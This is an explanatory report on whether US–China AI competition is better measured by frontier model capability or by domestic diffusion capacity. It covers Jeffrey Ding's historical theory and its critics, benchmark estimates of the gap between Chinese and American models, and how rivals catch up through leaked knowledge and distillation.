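# Diffusion capacity or frontier capability: how to measure the AI competition between the United States and China

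## The two measures and the argument between them

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments see the technology as a source of national power. Analysts compare the countries in two ways. Some look at which country's best models are more capable, and by how many months it leads. Others look at how many people, factories, hospitals and offices in each country use AI, and how much they get out of it. The two comparisons can put different countries ahead, and they point to different policies. Building the best model takes chips and research labs above all, while a government that wants wide use needs training, cheap software and help for small firms.

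Washington has mostly focused on the models themselves. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Munga (2026) writes that Washington defines winning as building the most advanced model. The best-known argument for measuring use instead comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained lasting advantage more by spreading new technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. If he is right, people who forecast a US–China AI race have been using the wrong measure.

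### What the terms mean

*Frontier capability* is what a country's best AI models can do at a given date. The *frontier gap* is how far one country's best models trail the other's, measured in months or in test scores. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, estimated in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

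People who follow the frontier often see *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as the end point. Definitions vary, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. It distinguishes that capability from deployment, which may come much later, and deployment from any transformation of society.

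A *general-purpose technology* is one that improves over time and finds uses in most sectors, as electricity did. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding adds a third criterion, that its benefits depend on other inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity raised productivity after engineers improved power generation and manufacturers reorganized their factories around it.

*Innovation capacity* is a state's ability to produce new-to-the-world technology. *Diffusion*, which comes afterwards, is the spread of a technology across a population of users, as Ding described it on a podcast of the think tank ECIPE (2025). *Diffusion capacity* is a state's ability to spread technology across its economy, as distinct from how far the technology has already spread.

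Two further terms describe the spread itself. The *adoption rate* is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts working-age adults and puts the rate at over 50 percent in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but under 10 percent in many poorer countries. *Intensity of use* is how much, and for what, adopters use the technology. The two can differ greatly. Ding cites a six-country survey from 2024 in which only 7 percent of American respondents, and 1 percent of Japanese ones, used ChatGPT every day. Many people in the survey had tried such tools once or twice, and they would all count toward an adoption rate.

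An invented example shows how one country can lead in frontier capability while another leads in diffusion. Suppose a lab in Country A builds the world's best AI model for scheduling factory machines. A's two largest manufacturers use it in all their factories, but smaller firms have nobody who can install it, so only 3% of the country's factories use it. Country B has no such lab, but its firms license a year-old version of the model, and its technical colleges train thousands of people to adapt it to a workshop. Five years later, 60% of B's factories use it.

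Country A leads in frontier capability and innovation capacity. Country B leads in adoption rate, 60 percent to 3 percent. It is less clear which country uses the model more intensively. If most of B's factories are only trying it on one machine, A's two giants may be getting far more out of it per factory. B's diffusion capacity, which none of these figures measures, lies in its colleges and its habit of licensing from abroad, and both will still be there when the next model is released.

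Ding would say that Country A has a *diffusion deficit*, his term for diffusion capacity that falls well short of innovation capacity. He calls the reverse a diffusion surplus, in a paper quoted by the newsletter ChinaTalk. His real-world example of a deficit is the Soviet Union. He told the South China Morning Post (2026) that it was a leading innovator in electricity, but that by 1970 the United States had spread electricity furthest.

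The two capacities often go together, as Ding (2023) conceded in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee. The country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it, and foreigners find it hard to absorb know-how that its inventors never wrote down. The choice of measure matters when a country is much stronger in one capacity than in the other.

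"Diffusion" has two meanings, which causes confusion. Ding means spread within a country's own economy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in 2025 that America must win both an innovation race and a diffusion race. As Munga reports it, the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly wins Smith's diffusion race. A country could do well at one kind of diffusion and badly at the other. For example, Chinese labs could supply half the world's developers with free models while most Chinese firms had no use for them. "Diffusion" here means domestic spread unless the text says otherwise.

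### The argument in five premises

Laid out in order, the case for diffusion runs as follows.

1. **AI is a general-purpose technology.** An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, offers a cautious yes: on early evidence, generative AI appears to be pervasive, to keep improving and to set off further innovation.
2. **With such technologies, lasting national advantage has come from spread, not from first invention.** This is Ding's historical theory, which he draws from the industrial revolutions.
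3. **A frontier lead is short-lived or not decisive.** Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, holds that no one country can monopolize foundational innovations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a related argument from resources: the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against $9.3 billion, without gaining a durable gap in capability.
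4. **Countries differ in diffusion capacity, and analysts can measure the difference.** Ding's own indicators include the share of firms that use cloud computing, the links between universities and industry, and the number of universities fit to train AI engineers.
5. **Forecasters of a US–China AI race built on frontier leads, so they tracked the wrong variable.** Ding's paper for RAND, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), makes the same charge against American strategy: national security circles are preparing for a sprint to AGI when the competition will be a long one over diffusion.

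If AI resembles electricity, and electricity rewarded the countries that spread it, there is reason to expect AI to do the same. But someone can accept both premises and still think AI will break the pattern, because no earlier technology could do research on its own successor. So the argument also needs the claim that frontier leads either fade or don't decide the outcome, which is the claim its opponents dispute most. The claim would hold if a lead lasted for years but the leader's firms made little use of the better models, or if a lead was very powerful but rivals erased it within months. It would fail only if a lead was both long enough and powerful enough to decide the outcome.

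A more practical requirement is that diffusion capacity be measurable. If nobody can measure it, the diffusion school could be right about history and still have no measure to base forecasts on. The first half of the last premise is a factual claim about what forecasters counted, which anyone can check against the forecasts, and the second half is the argument's conclusion.

Ding told the senators that his testimony was limited to economic competition, meaning a state's ability to exploit technological change and grow faster than its rivals. His readers sometimes overlook this limit. He allowed that it may be right to look at innovation first when the concern is prestige, control of supply chains or military power. But he added that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it throughout its branches.

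People who agree on the measure still disagree about which country is ahead. Ding wrote in 2024 that the United States seemed well placed to keep its advantage, because its businesses had adopted earlier digital tools much faster than China's. But in early 2026 he told the South China Morning Post that the Trump administration had done far more harm than good to America's ability to spread AI.

Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, agrees with Ding that diffusion ultimately matters most, but he sees local governments, state investors and large manufacturers in China all working to put AI into production. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he argues that leadership in frontier models does not by itself produce such an ecosystem. In CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Richard Gray and Michael Gary think it is unclear whether China has a diffusion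 advantage, because surveys of AI use in the two countries contradict one another.

### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

The people in this debate do not divide neatly into a frontier side and a diffusion side. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025), Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, sorted those who work on AI and national security into three camps. His labels are useful because he ties each camp's expectations to what it wants the United States to do.

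*Sprinters* believe AGI is close and that the country that reaches it first will hold an enduring, probably permanent, advantage. Webster puts Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk in this group, along with some national security officials such as Ben Buchanan. If they are right, training new models matters most, and the United States should build huge data centers quickly, hoard advanced chips and keep them from China. Other long-term defense programs would have to take lower priority, and Webster mentions a new fighter aircraft and a new attack submarine as programs that might be cut.

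*Marathoners* expect AI to change one sector after another, unevenly, with no AGI before 2030 and possibly none ever. They think inference (running finished models for users) will matter more than training. Webster calls them the dominant camp among experts in both countries and counts the China specialists Kyle Chan, Elsa Kania and Jordan Schneider among them. Their longer-term program consists of smaller data centers near users, a bigger electricity grid, more science and technology education, and partnerships with allies and India.

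*Skeptics*, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all. They worry about a bubble and unneeded data centers. They would spend on AI only where the benefit is beyond dispute, and would put defense money into ships and missiles.

Webster recommends the marathoners' approach for now because he thinks it is the easiest to scale up or down as events require. His camps overlap more than their labels suggest. For instance, skeptics and marathoners both point to slow deployment and differ mainly over how large AI's effects will eventually be. Hardly anyone in China publicly fits the sprinters' description, though Webster considers the lab DeepSeek an exception.

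Ding uses the same image, though he is not on Webster's lists. In the South China Morning Post interview, he contrasts an "innovation sprint" with a "diffusion marathon". The sprint, which he thinks many in Washington have in mind, ends within a few years, when one country develops AGI and gains a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. The marathon is the spread of AI into ordinary businesses, including small firms in inland Qinghai or Midwestern Iowa. It takes decades and has no obvious end.

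Not everyone on the frontier side would accept that description. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line. It lists four fronts of competition: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political resilience through the economic transition. It ranks intelligence first because it expects model capability to drive both geopolitics and adoption, but it grants that intelligence alone is not enough. According to Anthropic, China could overcome its deficit by putting slightly weaker models to use faster. Chen, on the diffusion side, comes close to agreeing. He calls frontier breakthroughs arguably the most important upstream variable and insists only that they do not automatically turn into use.

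Much of the remaining disagreement is about how fast AI spreads. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Ding replied in his ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. The two measures will give much the same result if AI spreads almost instantly, because the country with the best model will soon be using it everywhere, but if the spread takes decades, they can diverge for most of that period. Sarma and colleagues count the speed of diffusion among the main cruxes in AGI forecasting generally, along with the limits of current methods and how fast capability will grow.

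Others would rather not choose between two races. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five, including separate ones over the use of AI in national security organizations and in the economy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, still treats the competition as a marathon but measures each country's gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that spread AI quickly and carelessly could fall behind a slower one.

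### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- **January 2022:** Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022) presents Ding's argument, months before the chatbot boom.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **September 2023:** Ding tells the Senate intelligence committee that China has a diffusion deficit.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases a model that performs comparably to OpenAI's o1.
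- **July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race".
- **August 2025:** China's State Council details AI Plus, a national initiative to embed AI across the economy, society and government.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic gives selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that can find and chain software vulnerabilities on its own.
- **September and November 2026:** Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet twice, and their talks on AI center on the frontier.

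## Whether spread or invention decided earlier industrial revolutions

Ding's claim that spread matters more than invention is partly about the past. Ding argues against leading-sector theory, an older view that a state rises by dominating the new, fast-growing industries of its time. The IMF's (2024) review of Ding's book names the historian Paul Kennedy among those who popularized the theory. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of it as power through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

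In an interview with The Wire China, Ding described how leading-sector theorists think nations rise. If a country invents the smartphone, for example, it is at first the only one able to make it, so it exports phones at monopoly prices and reinvests the profits at home. It loses this advantage once rivals learn to make their own. If the theory is right, a government should fund elite research, guard its secrets and back the chosen industry.

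Ding splits technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (its first practical use) and diffusion. He thinks most analysts stop at innovation, when a general-purpose technology has done little for the economy. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an episode of the podcast The New Bazaar, he explained why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor that still drove every machine through the old shafts and belts. They gained little until they powered each machine separately and rearranged the whole factory.

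The two theories therefore lead a historian to look for different things.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where growth comes from | A few new industries and the profits on their exports | Many industries, old and new, that adopt the same technology |
| When it arrives | Soon after the breakthrough, while the monopoly lasts | Decades later |
| What the winner does better | Innovates first and keeps rivals out | Adopts faster and more widely |
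| Which institutions matter | Elite research centers, R&D budgets, close ties to key industries | Education and training that produce many ordinary engineers |

Ding calls the institutions in the last cell *skill infrastructure*. They provide the education and training that give an economy many competent users of a technology. In his book he writes that when adoption is the priority, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". Engineering disciplines turn pioneers' knowledge into standard practice that less gifted people can learn and use in a glassworks or a bank. Mechanical engineering did this for machinery, and computer science later did it for computers.

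He thinks common technical standards, competition between firms and the general level of income also affect how fast a technology spreads. He concentrates on skills because they feed into the other factors and are easier to compare across industries than, say, the strength of vested interests.

### Why slow growth can shift power

Small differences in growth compound, so a theory in which the payoff takes decades can still be a guide to power. Two economies might each produce 100 units a year, with one growing at 1.5 percent a year and the other at 2.5 percent, perhaps because its small firms learned to use computers sooner. After five years the faster one is about 5 percent larger, and a recession could easily hide the difference. After 30 years they produce about 156 and 210 units, so the faster one is 34 percent larger.

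Ding told Schneider in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that productivity growth matters so much because economic power is the easiest kind to convert into other kinds. A rich country can buy an army, and others tend to admire a country that keeps developing. He defines a great power as a state whose economy is both large and efficient, since a populous but inefficient country will struggle to keep growing.

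Ding's theory, like his Senate testimony, covers only long-run economic growth. A new weapon that decided a war within a year of its invention would neither confirm nor refute his historical cases.

### Britain, about 1780 to 1840

Britain's rise is the standard example of leading-sector theory. British inventors mechanized cotton spinning with machines such as the spinning jenny, and Britain dominated the new textile industry. According to the theory, the profits and know-how from textiles then drove growth in the rest of the economy. If so, growth should have come early and from cotton.

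Ding sides with economic historians who have revised that story to give more weight to iron machinery, which spread through a wide range of trades as iron became cheap. This spread was gradual and much less visible than the boom in cotton. Britain also had no clear lead in inventive talent. France produced many of the major breakthroughs, and Britain's industrial rivals had better higher education for expert scientists and engineers.

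Ding argues that Britain's advantage was in the skills of its ordinary workers. Mechanics' institutes gave working people access to applied mechanics, some through evening lectures, and the average machinist knew more than his counterpart abroad. A workshop owner who wanted to use iron machines could find someone to build and repair them.

Iron does not separate the two theories cleanly, though. Ding's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), lists iron and steam among the candidates under both. Iron was a fast-growing industry and also the material from which other industries built their machines. The dispute over Britain is therefore partly about which of these roles did more for growth, and separating them takes considerable historical judgment.

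### The United States and Germany, 1870 to 1914

Leading-sector theorists use Germany as their main example from the second industrial revolution. Germany had the best chemists, and Americans who wanted a doctorate in chemistry went there to study. Its firms also dominated the new chemical industry. Political scientists have often used this lead in chemistry to explain Germany's challenge to Britain.

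Yet it was the United States that overtook Britain in productivity. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut metal and wood precisely enough for manufacturers to make interchangeable parts. The owner of a broken rifle could then replace only the broken part. Manufacturers of sewing machines, bicycles and many other products adopted the method. The United States had a great many machines, though not the most sophisticated in the world. In 1907 American manufacturing had more than twice as much installed horsepower per worker as British or German manufacturing.

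Ding again points to training. Land-grant universities (public colleges that the states founded with federal land) taught practical mechanical engineering across the country, and engineers agreed on standards for basic things such as screw threads. Even in chemistry, where Germany led the science, American universities built a profession of chemical engineers who could move between oil refining, glass, ceramics and food processing.

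This case separates invention from adoption most clearly, because the country that gained most was, in Ding's words to The Wire China, "very far from the scientific research frontier". German science still had value. Germany also gained on Britain in these years, and leading-sector theorists can reasonably argue that their theory explains part of that rise. But they have difficulty explaining why the country with the weaker laboratories gained even more.

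### The United States and Japan, from 1960

Japan is the hardest case for leading-sector theory. By the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Ding cites a poll from the end of the decade in which more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet military threat. If leading sectors make great powers, Japan should have overtaken the United States.

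By Ding's account, Japan started at around 30 percent of American productivity and reached about 90 percent on total factor productivity, a measure of overall efficiency, before stalling in the 1990s. Ding attributes the stall to Japan's slow adoption of computers at home, above all in its service industries, even as it sold electronics to the world. The American lead in computerization widened during the 1990s.

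Japan also trained too few software engineers. Its education ministry tried to control the curriculum and concentrated resources in a few centers of excellence, while American universities could each design their own computer science program. The United States could also hire programmers from abroad, which Japan's immigration rules made difficult.

David Kang, a political scientist, doubts that computers had much to do with Japan's failure to match America's economy. He reviewed Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), to which Ding replied. By Kang's figures, Japan had about a third of America's population, so it would have needed three times America's income per person to have an economy of the same size. Kang also blames a complacent political culture that put off economic reform. Japan's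 economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. Kang calculates that if it had grown by 3 percent a year, it would have been almost as large as China's by 2019.

Ding replied that Japan had about half of America's population, and that he is comparing productivity as well as size. Japan's total output reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, and its output per person about 85 percent, so the challenge was real. This answers the population objection well, because population can't explain why output *per person* stopped catching up. It answers the reform objection less well, because a government that avoids hard decisions for 30 years may hold back productivity in many ways besides slow computerization. Ding himself told Schneider that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part.

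A defender of leading-sector theory could also argue that Japan dominated the wrong sectors. Ding's thesis discusses "Wintelism", named after Windows and Intel, in which American firms controlled the personal computer's operating systems and processors. If those were the true leading sectors, the theory still holds. But theorists who had pointed to televisions and memory chips in 1985 would be choosing their sectors after the outcome was known.

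### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is a simpler case of strong invention and weak spread. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country. It also had a large number of scientists and engineers with doctorates, and it had launched the first satellite. But the United States built the larger economy around satellites, and the Soviet economy never computerized at scale.

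Ding cites a 1969 CIA report that found that the Soviet Union lacked the fast, almost biological processes by which technology spread in America. Central planners could order a breakthrough or set a factory a production target, but they had more trouble getting small and medium-sized enterprises to want a new technique.

The Soviet case is good evidence that research spending doesn't guarantee growth, but it gives less support to the part of Ding's theory that concerns skills. The country had many trained scientists and failed anyway, apparently because its managers had little reason to adopt new technology. Ding could answer that doctorates measure the elite, while his theory is about ordinary engineers. Even so, the case suggests that an economy needs incentives as well as skilled people, though we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

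### The statistical test

Ding's thesis rested on the three industrial revolutions. For the book, he added a statistical chapter on software engineering and computers in which, according to Princeton University Press, he explores whether the theory holds beyond the great powers. If skill infrastructure drives diffusion, countries that are better at training software engineers should have computerized more, whether or not they were ever candidates for world leadership.

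Drezner, who also reviewed the book for the roundtable, thinks its quantitative evidence supports the thesis. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, find it useful that the book uses historical chapters to trace how the mechanism worked and statistics to check whether it applies more widely.

Ding argues that skills lead to adoption, adoption to productivity, and productivity to power, but the test covers only the first step. A relationship between software training and computer use supports that step, but it does not show whether the countries with more computers went on to grow faster. Computer use could also partly cause the training, since a country with many computers has more reason to train programmers.

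Ding relies on other research to link diffusion to growth. He told The New Bazaar that patents and R&D spending predict long-run productivity growth less well than indicators of diffusion capacity do. One of the better predictors was the number of books published on a technical subject, presumably because people write manuals for technologies that other people are using. Ding said the result surprised him and that patents and R&D still matter.

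### Few cases, and the benefit of hindsight

By the usual count, there have been only three industrial revolutions, and in each the winner differed from the losers in dozens of ways, so three cases can't rule out all the other explanations. Ding tries to get more evidence from each case by separately testing several predictions, such as whether growth came early or late, whether it came from one industry or many, and which schools and institutions were ahead. He also compares his theory with two further rivals. One is that states innovate when they face an outside threat, and the other is that different kinds of capitalism suit different kinds of innovation.

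This helps, but Drezner argues that the theory explains the past and is of little use for the present unless an analyst can recognize a general-purpose technology in advance. If green energy turned out to spread more widely than AI, a country might need quite different institutions to benefit from it.

Ding lists the steam engine, electricity and the computer as the great general-purpose technologies, but he explains Britain's lead by cheap iron and America's by machine tools. He may have good reason to do so. He estimates that general-purpose technologies often take four or five decades to have their full effect, so electricity may have come too late to explain an American lead that was in place by 1914. Still, a historian who knows which country won and can choose among several technologies has a fair chance of finding one that the winner adopted first.

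Wei and Solingen make a similar complaint about skill infrastructure. They want Ding to specify in advance which arrangements work, rather than infer this from the countries that succeeded. Ding accepts that he hasn't done this. The infrastructure has changed over time, from night lectures to computer science degrees, but he thinks it has always served to widen and systematize the engineering knowledge a technology requires. He suggests that decentralized systems may be better at this because they can respond as demand for skills shifts, but he leaves the question to future research.

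He has a better reply on identifying the technologies, because researchers have begun to measure how general a technology is before its full effects arrive. Sergio Petralia, for example, counts how many technical classes include patents that use a technology's vocabulary. AI scores high on a related measure of generality, since the patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology patents. Job advertisements show a similar breadth of demand.

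This reasonably supports the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, though it is better evidence of how many fields use AI than of how much they gain. Ding himself is cautious about the premise. Twenty or 25 years ago many people expected nanotechnology to transform the economy, and few talk about it now. His historical argument would also be stronger if somebody chose the technologies for the earlier revolutions by a fixed measure of this kind, without regard to which country won.

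### Which came first

Even if the winners did adopt more technology, they may have done so because they were already successful. Ding told The Wire China that wealthier countries adopt new technology faster because their firms have more money to spend on it. A historian could then see that a rich country had many machines and high productivity, and wrongly conclude that the machines caused the productivity.

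The American case is some evidence that wealth isn't the whole explanation, because Britain was the more productive economy in 1870 and should otherwise have mechanized faster. But the figure for horsepower per worker dates from 1907, when America had already done much of its catching up, so it can't show on its own whether mechanization or growth came first. Cause and effect are even harder to separate in Japan, whose economy stalled in the same decade that it fell further behind in computerization. Slow computerization probably held back growth, and the stagnant economy probably also led firms to buy fewer computers.

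Wei and Solingen also raise the possibility that technology spreads because a state has geopolitical ambitions or is at war. The ambition would then come first, and spreading technology would be one way the state pursues it.

Inventing a technology may also help a country adopt it. Ding acknowledged such a head start to the Senate, and he allows in his *Foreign Affairs* essay that more research spending and better laboratories would indirectly help AI spread. Wei and Solingen see this as an obvious objection to the theory, since countries with an early monopoly might also diffuse the technology most widely. They think the best answer is Japan, which led the new industries but computerized slowly. The reverse happened in the United States before 1914, when it adopted technology widely without leading the science.

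These examples show that a country can be strong in either invention or diffusion and weak in the other. Three or four famous cases are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because scholars remember the surprising ones. Trade probably weakens the link between the two capacities. Ding notes that even the most advanced economies now get most of their productivity gains from technology developed abroad, which a country can do only if it is good at absorbing other people's ideas.

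### Whether AI will take as long as electricity

Ding expects AI to take decades to spread because electricity and other earlier technologies did. Many of his critics think the comparison is out of date.

Schneider put a moderate version of the objection to him, arguing that the economy is already integrated across the country, venture capitalists are ready to fund new applications, and everyone knows there is money to be made, all of which was less true in 1880. Schneider himself worried that AI might spread so fast that voters and threatened industries would get politicians to block it.

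Ding used the switch from iron to steel to illustrate why technology spreads slowly. The historian Elting Morison wrote that by 1857 everything was in place for ironworkers to make the switch, yet it took decades. The new converter threatened their habits, their ranks and the security of their trade, and looked to them like "some catapult leveled against a walled town". Ding noted that this was one industry, and that a general-purpose technology has to overcome such resistance in nearly all of them.

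The delay in adopting electricity had two parts. The first was the wait for power stations, better turbines and wiring. This part should be much shorter for AI, which can mostly reach its users through computers and networks they already have. The second was the time people took to reorganize their work, and AI may well face a similar delay. A firm can give every employee an AI system in a week but leave their work organized as before, like the factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the belts.

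More radical critics say that AI will do the reorganizing itself, or will improve so quickly by automating its own research that we can learn nothing from past technologies. Ding told The New Bazaar that this is the main counterargument he hears from people in national security, and he called their expectation a conjecture. He thinks organizations will still need people to deploy and oversee AI systems, and that commercial use will be messier than the theory. But he didn't claim to have settled the matter, and he would like the debate to include more of both his own comparisons with similar technologies and what his critics see inside the leading labs.

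The nature of the technology could also undermine Ding's emphasis on engineers. Cardiff Garcia, the podcast's host, asked whether creativity or some other talent might matter more now that people expect AI to write the code. Ding thought it very well could, and that using AI agents might be largely about communicating clearly. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from every earlier case because it replaces workers, so that its self-replication becomes the main driver of its spread. If it does, a country could adopt AI widely with fewer of the ordinary engineers on whom Ding's theory depends.

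The long delay also makes the theory hard to check. If the full economic effects of AI take four or five decades from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, they will arrive in the 2060s or early 2070s. Drezner complains that even the most far-sighted politicians don't plan that far ahead, and that a country may have lost its lead decades before anyone notices. Ding wrote unapologetically that his job was to find out how technological revolutions change the balance of power, and that he leaves policymakers to do theirs. Until the full effects appear, anyone who wants to test his theory on AI has to look at the early steps in the process, namely who is training people and which firms have begun to change how they work.

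## When a lead in frontier models would decide the outcome

The countries that gained most from earlier technologies had decades to spread them. Many people who follow the AI frontier think there will be less time now. If one country's models became much better than its rival's, that country might be able to use the advantage before differences in training and adoption had time to matter. The third premise, that a frontier lead is short-lived or not decisive, therefore depends on how long leads in AI last and what a country could do with one.

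### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how many months Chinese models trail American ones on it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes a similar estimate from tests it runs itself, some of which it keeps private. It assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro this way (CAISI, 2026), and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later model from Z.ai, a Beijing company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

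| Source | Chinese model | Period | Gap to the American frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each date | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford HAI | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months |

Epoch AI also found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. China makes the strongest open-weight models, so this lag is also a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States.

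The gap has narrowed unevenly. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) uses Epoch's index to put the American lead at roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. By November 2025 the lead had grown back to about 9 points. A later comparison put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 points and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 158.

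A ranking taken on the day of a big release tends to overstate the position of the company behind it. Kimi K3's release in July 2026 convinced many people that China had caught up with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best public American models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third that month. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

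### Why scores and months disagree

Percentages are a poor way to express the gap. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* (2026) gives the Arena ratings behind Stanford's figure: 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. As with chess ratings, only the difference between them is meaningful. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the votes would be the same but the gap would be over 8 percent. The 39-point difference implies that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100.

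Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released a new model in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Stanford's figure was already below 3 percent in March, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing.

The choice of tests can matter even more. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it matched one about eight months old. On some tests, the models' scores hardly differ. In one set of high school competition problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

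Developers have reason to report the tests their models do well on, and questions from public tests can end up in training data. CAISI isn't neutral either, since it belongs to a government that wants American models to lead. But it committed to its tests before it had the results, which is some protection against bias.

To combine its tests, CAISI borrows a method from the grading of exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

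p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A gap of a few months between models can make a large practical difference. CAISI scores models by finding the values that best fit all the results, on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

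The size of a lead in months depends on how the gap is defined. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level). Kimi K3's backward-looking gap was about six weeks on Artificial Analysis's index and four to five months on Epoch's. The forward-looking gap was eleven months, because if Chinese progress continued on trend, it would take until March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026. These are one analyst's estimates from preliminary scores, but they differ mostly because of the definitions.

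The same gap in points can also represent a different number of months when progress changes speed. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average open-weight gap of 8 points in 2026 would equal about seven months of progress. But the measured lag was four months, presumably because American models had gained those points unusually quickly.

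A reasonable estimate is that China's best models were four to eight months behind those of the United States across many kinds of task in the first half of 2026. That gap is short compared with the time electricity took to spread. Whether it is short enough to support the third premise depends partly on how China has stayed so close.

### How rivals catch up

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article on the legal and security site Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that "knowledge is leaky", so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies also release model weights, which anyone can build on. DeepSeek used Meta's open models for some versions of R1, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

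A rival can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers, but kept its methods secret. Other labs now knew that the approach was worth funding, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They think AI is different because those industries depend on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down, while AI methods spread through papers, publicly available services and researchers who change jobs. But a frontier lab also needs chips and data centers, which don't spread in these ways. The more a lead depends on having more chips, the less their argument applies.

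The most disputed way of catching up is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a weaker model on answers from a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a model from Alibaba. Once the American model had solved a problem, the team could reuse the answer as often as it liked.

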